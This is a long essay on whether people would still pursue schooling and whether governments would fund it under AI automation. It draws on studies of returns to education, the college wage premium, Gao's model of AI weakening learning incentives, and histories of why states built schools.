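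Parents' income matters too. When Jensen split the Dominican boys by family income, he found that the information led the better-off half to complete 0.33 more years of school. The poorer half raised their expectations by nearly as much but got almost no more schooling, probably because their families needed the boys' wages or could not afford the costs. Among boys of similar age and school performance, those with twice the family income per person were about 16 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school. Richer families differ in other ways, so income may not explain the whole gap. But if the gains from automation were widely shared, this obstacle would shrink.

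Given the earnings the average boy expected, secondary school was a bad investment. Jensen calculated that even if it were free, the boy's expected lifetime earnings would be worth 11% more without it. Yet 55% of the boys who received no information went on to secondary school, and 30% finished. Some hoped to go to university, which they expected to pay better. Others may have liked school, wanted the respect that comes with a diploma, or had parents who insisted. Jensen's survey did not cover the boys' reasons for continuing.

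A rough estimate from the same data is that most of the schooling would remain even if it did not raise pay at all. The uninformed boys expected secondary school to add about 336 pesos to their monthly earnings. Depending on the method, a boy's chance of starting secondary school was 8 to 16 percentage points higher for each additional 1,000 pesos he expected, and his chance of finishing was 9 to 14 points higher. If the expected gain fell to zero and these relationships held, about 50–52% would still start and about 25–27% would still finish.

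However, these boys greatly underestimated the gain, so they had little expected gain to lose. Under the same assumptions, roughly 40% would have finished if they had known the true figure of about 1,300 pesos. Cutting the gain from that figure to zero would reduce the number who finished by about 30–40%. This comparison probably suits rich countries better, since Jensen notes that students there are fairly well informed about what a degree pays.

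Both estimates could be far off. Boys of 14 can only guess at their future pay, and random error in their answers makes the link between expectations and schooling look weaker than it is. Their expectations accounted for only 1–2% of the differences in how far they went in school. The estimate also describes one boy losing the wage gain while everyone around him still expects school to lead to a better job. If the gain disappeared for everybody, parents, teachers and taxpayers might become less willing to support schooling, or they might not, since people would also have more free time and fewer alternatives to school.

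In the Indian villages that the recruiters did not visit, 76% of girls aged 6 to 17 were in school, although only about a fifth of women aged 18 to 24 worked for pay outside the family and only 30% of young women expected to do so even before marriage. Most parents were therefore sending daughters to school without much prospect of a wage, though some probably expected an educated daughter to marry better. Enrolment in the sample fell from about 90% for girls aged 6 to 10 to 51% for those aged 11 to 17, so the reasons for keeping girls in school were much weaker for older girls.

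All these studies are of children and teenagers, and they stop well before the levels of education that matter most for research. Someone starting a doctorate has usually studied for 16 years or more and has several difficult years ahead. Habit, law and parental pressure can keep pupils in secondary school, but few adults start a doctorate for those reasons. None of the studies looked at what happens when a university degree or doctorate brings no wage gain, so any figure for how many people would still pursue one would be a guess.

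### How AI changes the reward for learning

AI could weaken the reason to learn long before it abolishes jobs. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao 2025), an economics paper from MIT, models a student who has an AI system to help with problems that range in difficulty from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The AI can attempt every problem up to difficulty *d* and gets each one right with probability *p*, but it can't solve anything harder. The student chooses how much to learn, and solves every problem up to that level without mistakes.

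Suppose the AI can attempt the easiest 75% of problems (*d* = 0.75) and gets 90% of those right (*p* = 0.9). A student who has learned to solve the easiest half can solve 72.5% with the AI's help: 50% alone, plus nine tenths of the next 25%. If she studies until she matches the AI, she can solve 75%, a gain of only 2.5 points. If she then masters the remaining quarter, she gains 25 points. Each point of extra learning adds a full point above the AI's level but only 1 − *p* of a point, here a tenth, below it, because there it helps only when the AI makes a mistake.

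As a result, nobody chooses to stop learning exactly at the AI's level. A student willing to learn that much for a tenth of the reward would learn at least a little more for the full reward. Students split into those who know less than the AI and rely on it for answers, and those who know more and use it to help them learn. People who find learning easier end up in the more knowledgeable group.

Better AI weakens the incentive to learn. Higher accuracy reduces the reward for learning anything the AI can already do, and a higher *d* means that students must learn more before they receive the full reward. In mathematics, where AI already solves research problems, *d* is close to 1. Under full automation, *d* and *p* would both be 1, and learning would bring no added reward at any level.

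AI can also make learning easier, as Khan hopes his tutor will. In Gao's model, students learn more if AI reduces the effort learning takes and does so most at advanced levels. But the more capable the AI already is, the larger those reductions must be to prevent more students from relying on it for answers.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Gao describes, high-school students with ordinary access to the AI model GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students who never had access, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Exam results did not fall with a version that withheld solutions. The experiment did not test whether students would choose to study at all, but it suggests that many will let a machine do the work when they can.

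Gao's model is theoretical, with no estimates from data, and it assumes that students value only the number of problems they can solve. Someone who enjoys understanding a proof gets a reward that does not depend on *d* or *p*. Schools can also create a reward. If half of a student's marks came from exams without AI, the reward for learning below the AI's level in this example would rise from 0.1 to 0.55. That would work as long as students cared about their marks, and many care now because employers and universities do.

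Computer science is an early test of how students react. *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (ABC News, 2026) reports that hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed and college enrolment in the subject is falling. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% in a year to 555, MarketWatch (2026) reported. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year but only 34 in the year below. *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026) reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026, a fall of almost 14%. These three institutions are not a national sample, and Tennessee still has nearly twice as many students in the subject as in 2015.

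American college enrolment is rising overall. In spring 2026, 18.6 million students were enrolled, 1.0% more than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The centre's early autumn figures, in *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), show undergraduate numbers up by 0.6%, with growth only at community colleges, which are cheap and mostly offer two-year courses. The investment model predicts this pattern when students become less sure how long a qualification will pay, although high fees elsewhere would have the same effect.

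Enrolment in master's programmes fell by 1.3% in the spring, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) describes a sharp decline in the autumn. It mentions new limits on federal graduate loans, affordability problems and uncertainty about AI in technology subjects, so AI is at most part of the cause.

So far, American students have mostly reacted to AI by changing subject, which they can do because other subjects still lead to jobs. If AI reduced graduates' pay in every field, changing subject would not help, and nobody can tell from today's enrolment of 18.6 million how many would still want a degree.

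## Employers' demand for skill and the supply of graduates

Families keep children in school partly because educated workers earn more. Employers pay that extra only when they need educated workers and cannot easily find enough of them. For most of the past century new technology increased employers' need for educated workers, but the first factories ran with workers who had very little schooling.

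### Early factories and schools

England industrialised first, so it is a natural place to check whether machines created a demand for education. In *Human capital formation from occupations*, de Pleijt and Weisdorf (2017) sorted the jobs of more than 30,000 English men by the skill each job required. The share of unskilled workers rose from 20% in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40% in the early nineteenth, mainly because semi-skilled manual jobs declined. Industrial work moved from workshops, where a craftsman might make a whole product, to factories, where many workers each repeated one simple step. Farming also lost skilled jobs as fewer people came to hold the land.

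The share of highly skilled workmen, such as those who built and ran machines, rose modestly over the same period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that such people made the Industrial Revolution possible. The development economist Blattman commented that, if Mokyr is right, about 650,000 additional high-skilled workers made the difference, and England needed a critical mass of skilled workers more than a skilled population.

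Reading and writing were a small part of the skill employers demanded in industrialising England. The economic historian David Mitch found that only a small minority of jobs in Victorian England strictly required literacy. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes a later project that classified the jobs of 2.6 million English men and compared areas with many and few steam engines. Areas with more engines had more skilled workers, but not higher literacy or school enrolment.

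In Prussia, schooling and industry were more closely linked, but most children already attended primary school when factories were still rare. The economists Sascha Becker, Erik Hornung and Ludger Woessmann compared Prussian counties and found that those with more schooling early in the nineteenth century later developed more industry, except in textiles. They suggest that educated workers made it easier to adopt machines that the British had invented. Employers' demand therefore cannot explain why Prussia built the schools, and the state's own reasons probably explain it better.

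In France, a small educated elite seems to have mattered more for growth than general literacy did. The economists Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer counted the subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the great Enlightenment reference work, in each French city. Cities with more subscribers grew faster once industrialisation began, while literacy rates did not predict growth. Subscribers were also rich, and their wealth could have helped their cities in other ways, although the economists tried to allow for this.

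An economy can grow for decades on the knowledge of a few people. If AI takes over much of today's expert work, employers could again want a small number of highly trained people and have little use for more, as in early industrial England.

### The American high school movement

In the United States, employers were short of educated workers for most of the nineteenth century. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) compares the pay of clerks, who typically needed a high school education, with that of production workers. Its data for the earliest years come from records of civilians hired by the US military. The pay gap widened from the 1820s to 1914. Large firms that used steam and later electricity needed people to keep their books and write their letters, but few young Americans could attend high school, so clerks faced little competition for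 their jobs.

From about 1910, communities across the United States opened high schools, and by 1940 the typical young American had graduated from one. In the 1930s the country was still almost alone in offering free secondary schooling, as the economist Susskind pointed out in *Education* (2026), a lecture on automation. Americans born in 1876 had 7.3 years of education by the age of 30, and those born in 1951 had 13.2. Over that period each generation received about two more years than its parents.

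The pay advantage of high school graduates fell from 1914 to 1960, but attendance kept rising. The advantage was large at first because employers had been short of clerks for decades, and even as it shrank, it probably still covered the cost of staying in school.

Years of education rose more slowly for people born after 1951. Those born in 1993 had only 1.13 more years of education than those born in 1951 (Katz 2025, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*). Access to college kept growing after 1980, but an increasing share of the growth was at colleges with less money to spend on each student.

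### The race between education and technology

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the labour market in 1974 as a race in which technology raises the demand for educated workers while schools raise the supply. Goldin and Katz applied the idea to American history in their 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*. The central equation is:

ln(*w*ₛ ÷ *w*ᵤ) = [*D* − ln(*L*ₛ ÷ *L*ᵤ)] ÷ σ

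Here *w*ₛ is the wage of graduates and *w*ᵤ the wage of everyone else, and *L*ₛ and *L*ᵤ are the amounts of work the two groups supply. People who attended college without finishing count half in each group. *D* is relative demand, meaning how strongly the technology of the time favours graduates. The equation uses logarithms (ln) because a small change in the logarithm of a quantity is roughly the percentage change in that quantity.

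The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace graduates with non-graduates, or the reverse. The lower σ is, the more a shortage of graduates raises their pay relative to non-graduates. Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62, which means that a 10% increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 6%.

Suppose that σ is 1.6 and the supply of graduates, relative to other workers, grows by 2% a year.

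- **Demand grows by 3.5% a year.** The premium changes by (3.5 − 2) ÷ 1.6, so graduates' relative pay rises by about 0.9% a year.
- **Demand falls by 1% a year.** The premium changes by (−1 − 2) ÷ 1.6, so graduates' relative pay falls by about 1.9% a year.

If graduates initially earned 78% more than other workers, the falling demand in the second case would cut this premium to about 47% in ten years and to zero in about 31. In practice, fewer people would go to college as the premium fell. To keep the premium steady, the number of graduates relative to other workers would have to shrink by 1% a year.

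The equation is seriously limited as a guide to full automation because it determines only the ratio between two wages. If machines cut the pay of lawyers and cleaners by the same proportion, the college wage premium would not change. In the model, technology makes workers more productive or shifts work from one group to the other, but it never does a whole job without people.

### How well the model fits

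Autor and colleagues calculated the average annual percentage change in supply and demand in the United States from 1914 to 2017.

| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Relative demand for graduates | Relative pay of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.57 | 1.66 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

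Between 1914 and 2017, the supply of graduates relative to other workers grew about fifteenfold, yet their relative pay ended slightly higher. Without any growth in demand, a much smaller increase in supply would have eliminated their pay advantage. This supports the argument from schooling, because a very large number of educated Americans found well-paid work. It also means that the expansion depended on a century of rising demand.

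However, economists calculate demand, *D*, from measured pay and supply because nobody observes it directly. For 1979–1999, for example, demand growth is 2.28 + 1.62 × 1.19, or about 4.21% a year. The columns of the table therefore always agree with one another, so their agreement is not evidence for the model.

A better test is to assume that demand grows smoothly and see whether changes in supply predict the ups and downs of the premium. Autor and colleagues found that they mostly do, with an equation that accounts for about 95% of the variation over 59 years of data. But the equation fits so well partly because the researchers allowed demand growth to speed up after 1959 and slow down after 1992, and the model explains neither change. It also misses some large movements, such as the narrowing of the 1940s, which they attribute to strong unions, a shortage of workers and government pressure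 on wages.

The model is most useful for explaining why the premium rose so much after 1980. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the change from earlier decades to slower growth in the supply of graduates and only 38% to faster growth in demand, although computers are the popular explanation for the rise. In the Katz slides that update the analysis, slower supply growth accounts for about three quarters. A shortage of graduates made college more profitable, so the high premium of the 1990s is poor evidence of what graduates would earn if nearly everyone had a degree.

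### The slowdown after 2000

In 1980 the average American graduate earned about 39% more than a worker who had finished only high school. The premium had reached 79% by 2000 and was slightly below that in 2023, according to McKay's *What happened to the college wage premium* (2025). Katz, using a somewhat different measure, finds that it kept rising until 2015. By either measure, it has been far below the race model's prediction for the 2020s. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's hostile essay *Labor Day 2025 the great crash of the economists* (2025) argues that the data have contradicted the theory for 25 years.

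Defenders of the model can reply that demand grew more slowly, but they need evidence for this that is independent of pay. They infer demand from pay, so they could explain any lower-than-expected premium the same way.

McKay reports that in 2010 American employers posted 1.2 online job advertisements that required a degree for every one that did not, and that by 2020 this ratio had halved to 0.6. Part of the fall may have come from restaurants, shops and warehouses moving their advertisements online, but the fall is hard to reconcile with a growing shortage of graduates.

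Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) concluded in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* that growth in the premium slowed mainly because of changes in demand for graduates. Graduates' share of the American labour force rose from 31% in 2000 to 45% in January 2025, but the number of graduates had also grown quickly in the 1980s, when the premium was rising. They also found that employers could replace graduates with high school leavers more easily than before. One possible reason is that most people now know how to use a computer.

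A higher σ makes the premium respond less to changes in supply and demand. If σ were 3 instead of 1.6 in the earlier example, falling demand would reduce graduates' relative pay by 1% a year instead of 1.9%. The fall is smaller because other people can do more of graduates' work. AI could have a similar effect. Chalkbeat describes a study in which highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace problem, but the difference shrank substantially when both groups had AI.

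Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand proposed that demand for cognitive tasks stopped rising and began to fall around 2000. In their account, firms needed many skilled people while they were installing computers and reorganising around them, and fewer once the systems were in place. Graduates then took less demanding jobs, and people with less schooling moved into still less demanding jobs or out of work. If this account is right, mass higher education looked so profitable in the preceding decades partly because of a temporary demand for skilled people.

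In *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) offer a related explanation. They think graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers do, but that this advantage fades as a technology becomes standard and easy to use. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows the pattern in job advertisements. For the newest technologies, employers advertise about as many jobs for graduates as for everyone else. For technologies 70 to 80 years old, they advertise only about one job for graduates for every five for others.

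In a newer version of the paper, *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, the burst of new technology that began in the 1970s raises the skill premium by 32% in the model, and invention slows in the 2000s. This gives optimists some hope, since AI could start another burst and make people who learn quickly valuable again, but they would have this advantage only while people adapt to new technologies faster than machines do.

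In Britain, by contrast, the share of workers with degrees rose steeply after the early 1990s, yet the wage premium for a degree barely changed, according to the economists Richard Blundell, David Green and Wenchao Jin. In the race model, this requires demand to have kept almost exact pace with supply for two decades, which would be quite a coincidence. Blundell, Green and Jin suggest instead that the growing supply of graduates helped raise demand for them by changing how firms worked. In their account, once there were enough graduates, firms could let ordinary employees make more decisions, a way of working that uses graduates well and that American firms had already developed.

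### The latest figures

The American college wage premium has fallen since 2022. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín compared graduates with all workers who lack a degree, a larger group than high school graduates alone. The premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 on a logarithmic scale, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). That is a fall from 87% to 78%, which returns the premium to its mid-1990s level. After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% and other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

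Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that relative demand for graduates fell every year from 2022 to 2026, the only sustained fall in a series that begins in 1914. The fall is probably small so far. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.62, the drop in the graduate wage premium implies that demand grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than supply. If supply was still growing at roughly its 1999–2017 rate of 1.96% a year, demand had stopped growing but had barely begun to shrink.

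They attribute 28% to 32% of the drop to AI. They measure a job's exposure to AI with an index of how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. In 2022, graduates' jobs averaged 0.473 on this index and other jobs averaged 0.302. By 2026, full exposure was associated with log wages 0.086 lower than no exposure. Multiplying that by the gap of 0.171 between the two groups gives about 0.015, a little under a third of the total fall of 0.051.

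They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and the post on Marginal Revolution doubts that AI was the cause. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) warns that the premium had already stopped rising before 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute an older trend to AI. Katz's slides also mention inflation, a worker shortage after the pandemic that may have raised low wages, and remote work, for which some graduates may accept lower pay.

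Official figures point the same way, but the recent change is small. In the third quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker with at least a bachelor's degree earned $1,752 a week and the median high school graduate earned $993, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The premium was 76%, down from 78% a year earlier, when the figures were $1,747 and $980. Prices rose by 3.5% over the year, so real earnings fell for both groups. They rose for workers who had not finished high school, whose median weekly earnings went from $777 to $819.

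These averages also don't show how the premium grows over a career. *Practice Makes Perfect* cites research by the economist David Deming, who found that it rises from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55, largely because graduates move into professional jobs where experience pays well. Most of the graduates in today's average chose their careers long before modern AI, so the current premium is a poor guide for someone starting college now, who needs to know whether those jobs will still reward experience in the 2050s.

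### Can graduates create their own demand?

In the race model, technology changes independently of the supply of skilled workers. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues instead that inventors respond to who is available to use their inventions. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) summarises this theory of directed technical change, in which innovation goes towards whichever workers or resources promise the most profit. For example, software for engineers is more worth developing in a country with millions of graduates than in one with few, because it has more potential customers. Once developed, the software makes engineers more productive and more valuable to employers.

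A larger supply of graduates therefore lowers their relative pay at first, because more people compete for the same jobs, but later pushes it up, because inventors produce more tools for them. In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, the second effect outweighs the first if σ is greater than 2. With σ at 1.62, a 10% increase in relative supply would still reduce graduates' relative pay in the long run, but by about 3.8% instead of 6.2%. In versions where inventors can build on earlier tools for the same group, relative pay can rise at a lower σ. Most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 2.5, according to Autor and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether more graduates raise or lower their relative pay in the long run.

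Acemoglu's theory fits some of the history well. The number of American graduates surged in the 1970s, just before computers spread through offices and the graduate wage premium rose sharply. In industrial England, large numbers of unskilled migrants came to the cities from the countryside and Ireland, and factory owners adopted machines that unskilled people could run. But slower growth in the supply of graduates accounts for most of the premium's rise in the 1980s. Blundell, Green and Jin also explain the British case without new inventions, by firms adopting methods already in use elsewhere.

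If the theory is broadly right, it strengthens the case for educating almost everyone. Someone who counted the jobs for university graduates in 1910 would have concluded that the country needed very few. That would have been wrong, partly because graduates changed what employers could do. Anyone who says today that there would be no work for a billion trained researchers could be making the same mistake.

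After automation, the effect the theory describes could hurt graduates. A company can sell software that helps an engineer or a system that does the engineer's job, and the more employers spend on engineers, the more a system that replaces them is worth. Graduates' high pay and large numbers make their work an attractive target for AI companies. Under partial automation both kinds of product can succeed, and the effect on graduates depends on which spreads faster. Under full automation a machine alone would be cheaper than an engineer with any tool, so inventors would have no commercial reason to make tools for engineers.

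Schools could make the problem worse by teaching what AI helps them teach. Peterson asked 20 educators to rate how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and compared their ratings for 90 skills with an index of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The skills whose teaching they expected AI to improve most also tended to be the more replaceable ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence, because the survey was small and Peterson used language models to build the index. But the pattern is plausible, because skills with clear rules and checkable answers suit both an AI tutor and an AI worker. In the terms of the race model, the supply of skills would then rise fastest where demand was falling.

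### When more education is not enough

For most of the past century, governments that worried about automation called for more education, at first by sending more people to school and later through more advanced study. In 1996 President Bill Clinton wanted the 13th and 14th years of education to be as universal as the first 12. England began to require coding lessons for children from the age of five in 2014. By January 2026, Susskind notes, Anthropic was reporting that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own code. Susskind concludes that nobody can reliably identify skills that machines will not learn, and recommends both teaching basic skills such as reading and mathematics and offering serious training throughout life. The United States spends about $18,000 a year on each public school pupil but only about $10 on the average adult's education.

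Susskind distinguishes two ways technology can leave people without work. In **frictional technological unemployment**, there are jobs, but the people who need them cannot take them. In **structural technological unemployment**, there are not enough jobs.

Education only partly helps with frictional unemployment. Suppose an insurance office replaces a clerk with AI while a hospital 200 miles away is short of nurses. If the clerk lacks the training, a nursing course would fix that. But a course would do little if he is unable to move or feels that nursing is not a job for someone like him.

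Education does not solve structural unemployment. If there are jobs for only 80 of every 100 people who want one, training all 100 may change who is hired, but 20 will still be out of work. The number of jobs can change, and Acemoglu's theory gives one reason why better-educated people might attract new ones. But that can happen only while there is still work that employers would rather give to people than to machines.

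Susskind thinks that frictional unemployment is the main problem now and will be for some years, and that education is therefore still the best available response. Susskind also thinks people should take seriously the possibility of structural unemployment later in the century, which would leave two problems that schools cannot solve. Wages would no longer share out income well enough, so the state would have to do much more to share it out, and people without jobs would need another way to feel that they were contributing to society.

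## Why governments built schools, and what they do when they need few skilled workers

If degrees stopped raising anyone's pay, many people who still wanted one would need someone else to pay for it, most likely the state. Governments already pay for most primary and secondary schooling. Whether they would keep paying after automation depends on what they want from it. If they built schools mainly to get skilled workers, they would lose that reason once machines did the work. But Prussia had most of its children in primary school while factories were still rare, so governments must have had other reasons too.

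### Schools as a defence against rebellion

In *Education or Indoctrination?*, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) argues that many governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling to make the poor obedient. A ruling elite that wants to stay in power can use force, make concessions or teach the next generation to accept its rule. Schools are expensive and take decades to have that effect, so many politicians see no need for them in peaceful years. A violent revolt makes the population look more dangerous and may show that the police and army cannot always control it. Proposals for mass schooling that failed before can then win support.

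Frederick II of Prussia made primary school compulsory in the countryside in 1763. He wanted rural teachers to educate children "far enough that they neither steal nor murder", but feared that children who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks. His advisers proposed a separate curriculum for rural schools, so that nothing children learned there would help them get a job in a city, according to a passage from Paglayan's *Raised to Obey* quoted in Econlib's *Obedience School*.

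Paglayan tested the theory with primary enrolment figures for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015. In the 12 that had a civil war under an undemocratic government, about 20% of children were in primary school just before the war and 32% were twenty years after it. Paglayan compared these countries with others that had no civil war, to estimate how much of the increase would have happened anyway, and concluded that the wars added 11.2 percentage points. Enrolment had followed similar paths in both groups before the wars. Banking crises, which also destabilise governments but do not threaten public order in the same way, had no such effect.

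Twelve countries is a small sample, and many other things change after a civil war. Enrolment also depends on whether parents want to send their children, as Paglayan acknowledges. A closer look at one war, in Chile in 1859, addresses some of these problems. Rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker president and less Church influence over the state. At first they outnumbered the government's forces by four to one, and the government took several months to defeat them.

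Bills to organise primary schooling nationally had failed in Chile's Congress in 1843 and 1849. A year after the war, Congress passed a law that made the central government the main provider of primary schools, banned fees and set a national curriculum with a strong emphasis on morality and religion. Primary enrolment rose from 12.3% to 19% over the following decade. The government concentrated its effort on Atacama. It built hardly more schools in provinces where the army had put down the rebellion easily than in provinces that had never rebelled. Paglayan combined data from other provinces into a statistical stand-in for Atacama and estimated that Atacama would have had 26% fewer schools without the rebellion.

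Other explanations fit the Chilean case less well:

- **Concessions to the rebels.** The rebels opposed Church influence, but the government gave them Catholic schools.
- **Skills for mining.** The neighbouring province of Coquimbo also lived on mining, but its rebels were easy to defeat and it got far fewer new schools.
- **Preparation for a foreign war.** The sharpest increase in Atacama came in 1864, when Chile was at peace with its neighbours.
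- **More tax revenue.** National revenue fell between 1859 and 1864.

In his 1857 and 1858 speeches to Congress, President Manuel Montt mentioned primary schools only briefly and with satisfaction. A month after the war, he blamed the disorder on the ignorance of the masses and called for schools that would enlighten them by "correcting their bad habits and teaching them proper behavior".

The education historian Zimmerman (2025), reviewing *Raised to Obey*, praises the book highly but doubts that Paglayan's theory fits every case. Zimmerman doubts that some of the legislators in the book were a threatened elite, because they attacked elites themselves and the danger they warned of was mostly imaginary. If a threat counts whenever a politician believes in it, almost any education law could fit the theory. The Chilean evidence is stronger because the threat there was a real army.

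Paglayan does not claim that the schools made people obedient. A child who learns to read the catechism can also read a newspaper, and many people surely used their schooling in ways their rulers never intended. The rulers' motives are therefore better evidence of which schools a state will pay for than of what people will do with their schooling.

### Armies, nations and imitation

Governments also wanted soldiers. Paglayan cites research showing that wars between states in nineteenth-century Europe often led to education reforms, but does not think war explains everything. In 1754, before the Seven Years War began, Frederick II had already approved plans much like the 1763 decree, and only about a quarter of the wars in Latin America between 1810 and 1900 were between states.

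After Prussia defeated France in 1870, French spending on primary schools rose sharply. This may have been a military response, but the defeat also brought down the emperor and led to a more democratic republic, so politicians may have been responding to voters. The French case alone cannot separate these causes.

Some sociologists see schooling mainly as a way to build nations. *The Political Construction of Mass Schooling* (1987) describes state schools as part of the competition among European states, each trying to turn its population into a nation. According to *Societal Consequences of Higher Education* (Schofer, Ramirez and Meyer, 2020), governments often imposed schools on reluctant populations. The schools gave people who spoke different languages a common language and identity, and produced a workforce for growing industries.

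Once a few powerful states had national school systems, others copied them. Dozens of officials from Europe and the Americas travelled to Prussia to see its schools. They included Horace Mann from the United States and Domingo Sarmiento, an Argentine exile whom the Chilean government sent to study schools abroad. In *Explaining the origins and expansion of mass education*, Boli, Ramirez and Meyer (1985) argue that theories about class inequality or the need for different kinds of worker overlook how universal mass schooling became. Very different countries ended up with similar systems, which is easier to explain if governments were adopting a shared idea of what a modern country has.

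The idea of imitation also covers universities, unlike Paglayan's theory. In *The World-Wide Expansion of Higher Education in the Twentieth Century*, Schofer and Meyer analysed enrolment in many countries from 1900 to 2000. Enrolment grew faster almost everywhere after 1960, in rich and poor countries alike. It was higher in countries that were richer or had more secondary schooling, but also in those with more links to international organisations. Schofer and Meyer conclude that governments once worried about "overeducation", meaning more educated people than suitable jobs, but later came to see education as human capital that could bring unlimited progress.

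A rise that happens everywhere at once could have other worldwide causes, such as trade, new technology or growing incomes, and governments that join many international organisations may differ from others in ways that also favour universities. The development economist Pritchett (2020) calls imitation a strong conjecture and finds it more promising than the idea that governments provide schools because schools are good for people or because voters demand them. Pritchett adds that copying may also help poor teaching persist, which makes sense because a government that wants to look modern can build schools and enrol pupils without checking whether they learn.

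Imitation and fear of rebellion can both help explain why governments built schools. Chilean politicians had known about European school systems since the 1840s, but the national law passed only after the war.

### Votes

The economic historian Peter Lindert argued that the spread of voting rights was a leading cause of the rise of primary schooling. Poor families gain the most from schools funded partly by richer people's taxes, so we would expect politicians to build more of them once the poor can vote.

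Democracy mostly came too late to explain the spread of primary schooling. In Europe and Latin America, as Paglayan points out, most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived. Records for 109 countries show a similar pattern in most of the world. In the average country that became a democracy, about 70% of children were in primary school just before the change. Enrolment was about 30 percentage points higher after countries became democratic than before, but it was rising just as fast in countries that stayed undemocratic. After allowing for that, the average effect of democracy is close to zero.

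Democracy expanded primary schooling in the quarter of countries where most children had previously lacked it. Elsewhere, most voters' children already had primary school, and new democracies expanded secondary schooling instead, even though many poor children still had no primary school. Politicians seem to have expanded the next level of schooling that the majority lacked.

Voters could still want schooling after full automation, so their demand might continue to support it, though probably not to the point of universal provision. In the OECD countries, 48% of young adults already have a tertiary qualification. If politicians respond to the majority, they have good reason to expand universities until somewhat more than half of families benefit, but much less reason to continue until almost all do.

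### Employers and churches

Factory owners had little need for educated workers at first, but many later campaigned for public schools that they would have to help pay for. Galor and Moav (2006) explain why in *Das Human-Kapital*. As industry developed, skilled workers could produce more with the new machines, so owners earned more from their machines when workers had more schooling.

They also gained more from a little schooling for everyone than from a lot for a few. Suppose a worker's first year of schooling adds 10 to annual output, the second adds 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4. If 20 workers each get one year, output rises by 200. If five workers each get four years, which takes the same 20 years of teaching, output rises by only 140.

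No single owner wanted to pay for schooling, because workers could take their skills to a competitor. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that a manufacturer who set up schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit". Poor parents could not borrow to pay for schooling. Funding schools through taxes solved both problems. British manufacturers had another reason to worry after the Paris Exhibition of 1867, where Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactured goods.

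To test the theory, Galor and Moav examined how members of Parliament voted on the Balfour Act of 1902, which set up publicly supported secondary schools in England. Members from counties whose industries used more skilled workers were more likely to vote for it. This is good evidence that industry influenced the vote, but members had other reasons too. The Act also gave local tax money to Church schools, which many Protestants outside the Church of England strongly opposed. The vote also cannot explain why Prussia and France set up primary schools long before 1902.

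Galor adds that landowners often opposed mass schooling because educated farm workers were more likely to leave. Factory owners and landowners could therefore disagree about schools, although both were rich.

Religion affected schooling too. Martin Luther wanted every Christian to be able to read the Bible, which gave Protestant communities a reason to teach all their children, including girls. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant counties in Prussia had higher literacy in the nineteenth century. Protestant areas might have been different before they changed religion, so they also used distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town. Protestantism spread outwards from there, and closer places were more likely to adopt it. This method works only if distance from Wittenberg affected literacy through religion alone.

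### Which reasons would last

Most of these motives could survive full automation in some form, but few of them would lead a government to pay for advanced study.

| Why governments supported schools | After full automation | Schooling this would support |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent rebellion | Lasts while rulers fear the population | Basic schooling with a controlled curriculum |
| To train soldiers | Ends if machines do the fighting | None |
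| To unite a nation | Lasts | A common language and history |
| To match other countries | Lasts while other countries keep spending | All levels, including universities |
| To win votes | Lasts in democracies | Whatever most voters want and lack |
| To supply employers | Ends | None |
| To teach a religion | Lasts | Reading for everyone, advanced study for some clergy |

Of these motives, the wish to match other countries has the most uncertain future. Governments copied each other's university expansion partly because they believed graduates would make their countries richer. If machines made graduates unnecessary, that belief would weaken and the old fear of overeducation could return. But many governments also came to see education as a human right, and that idea does not depend on graduates being useful.

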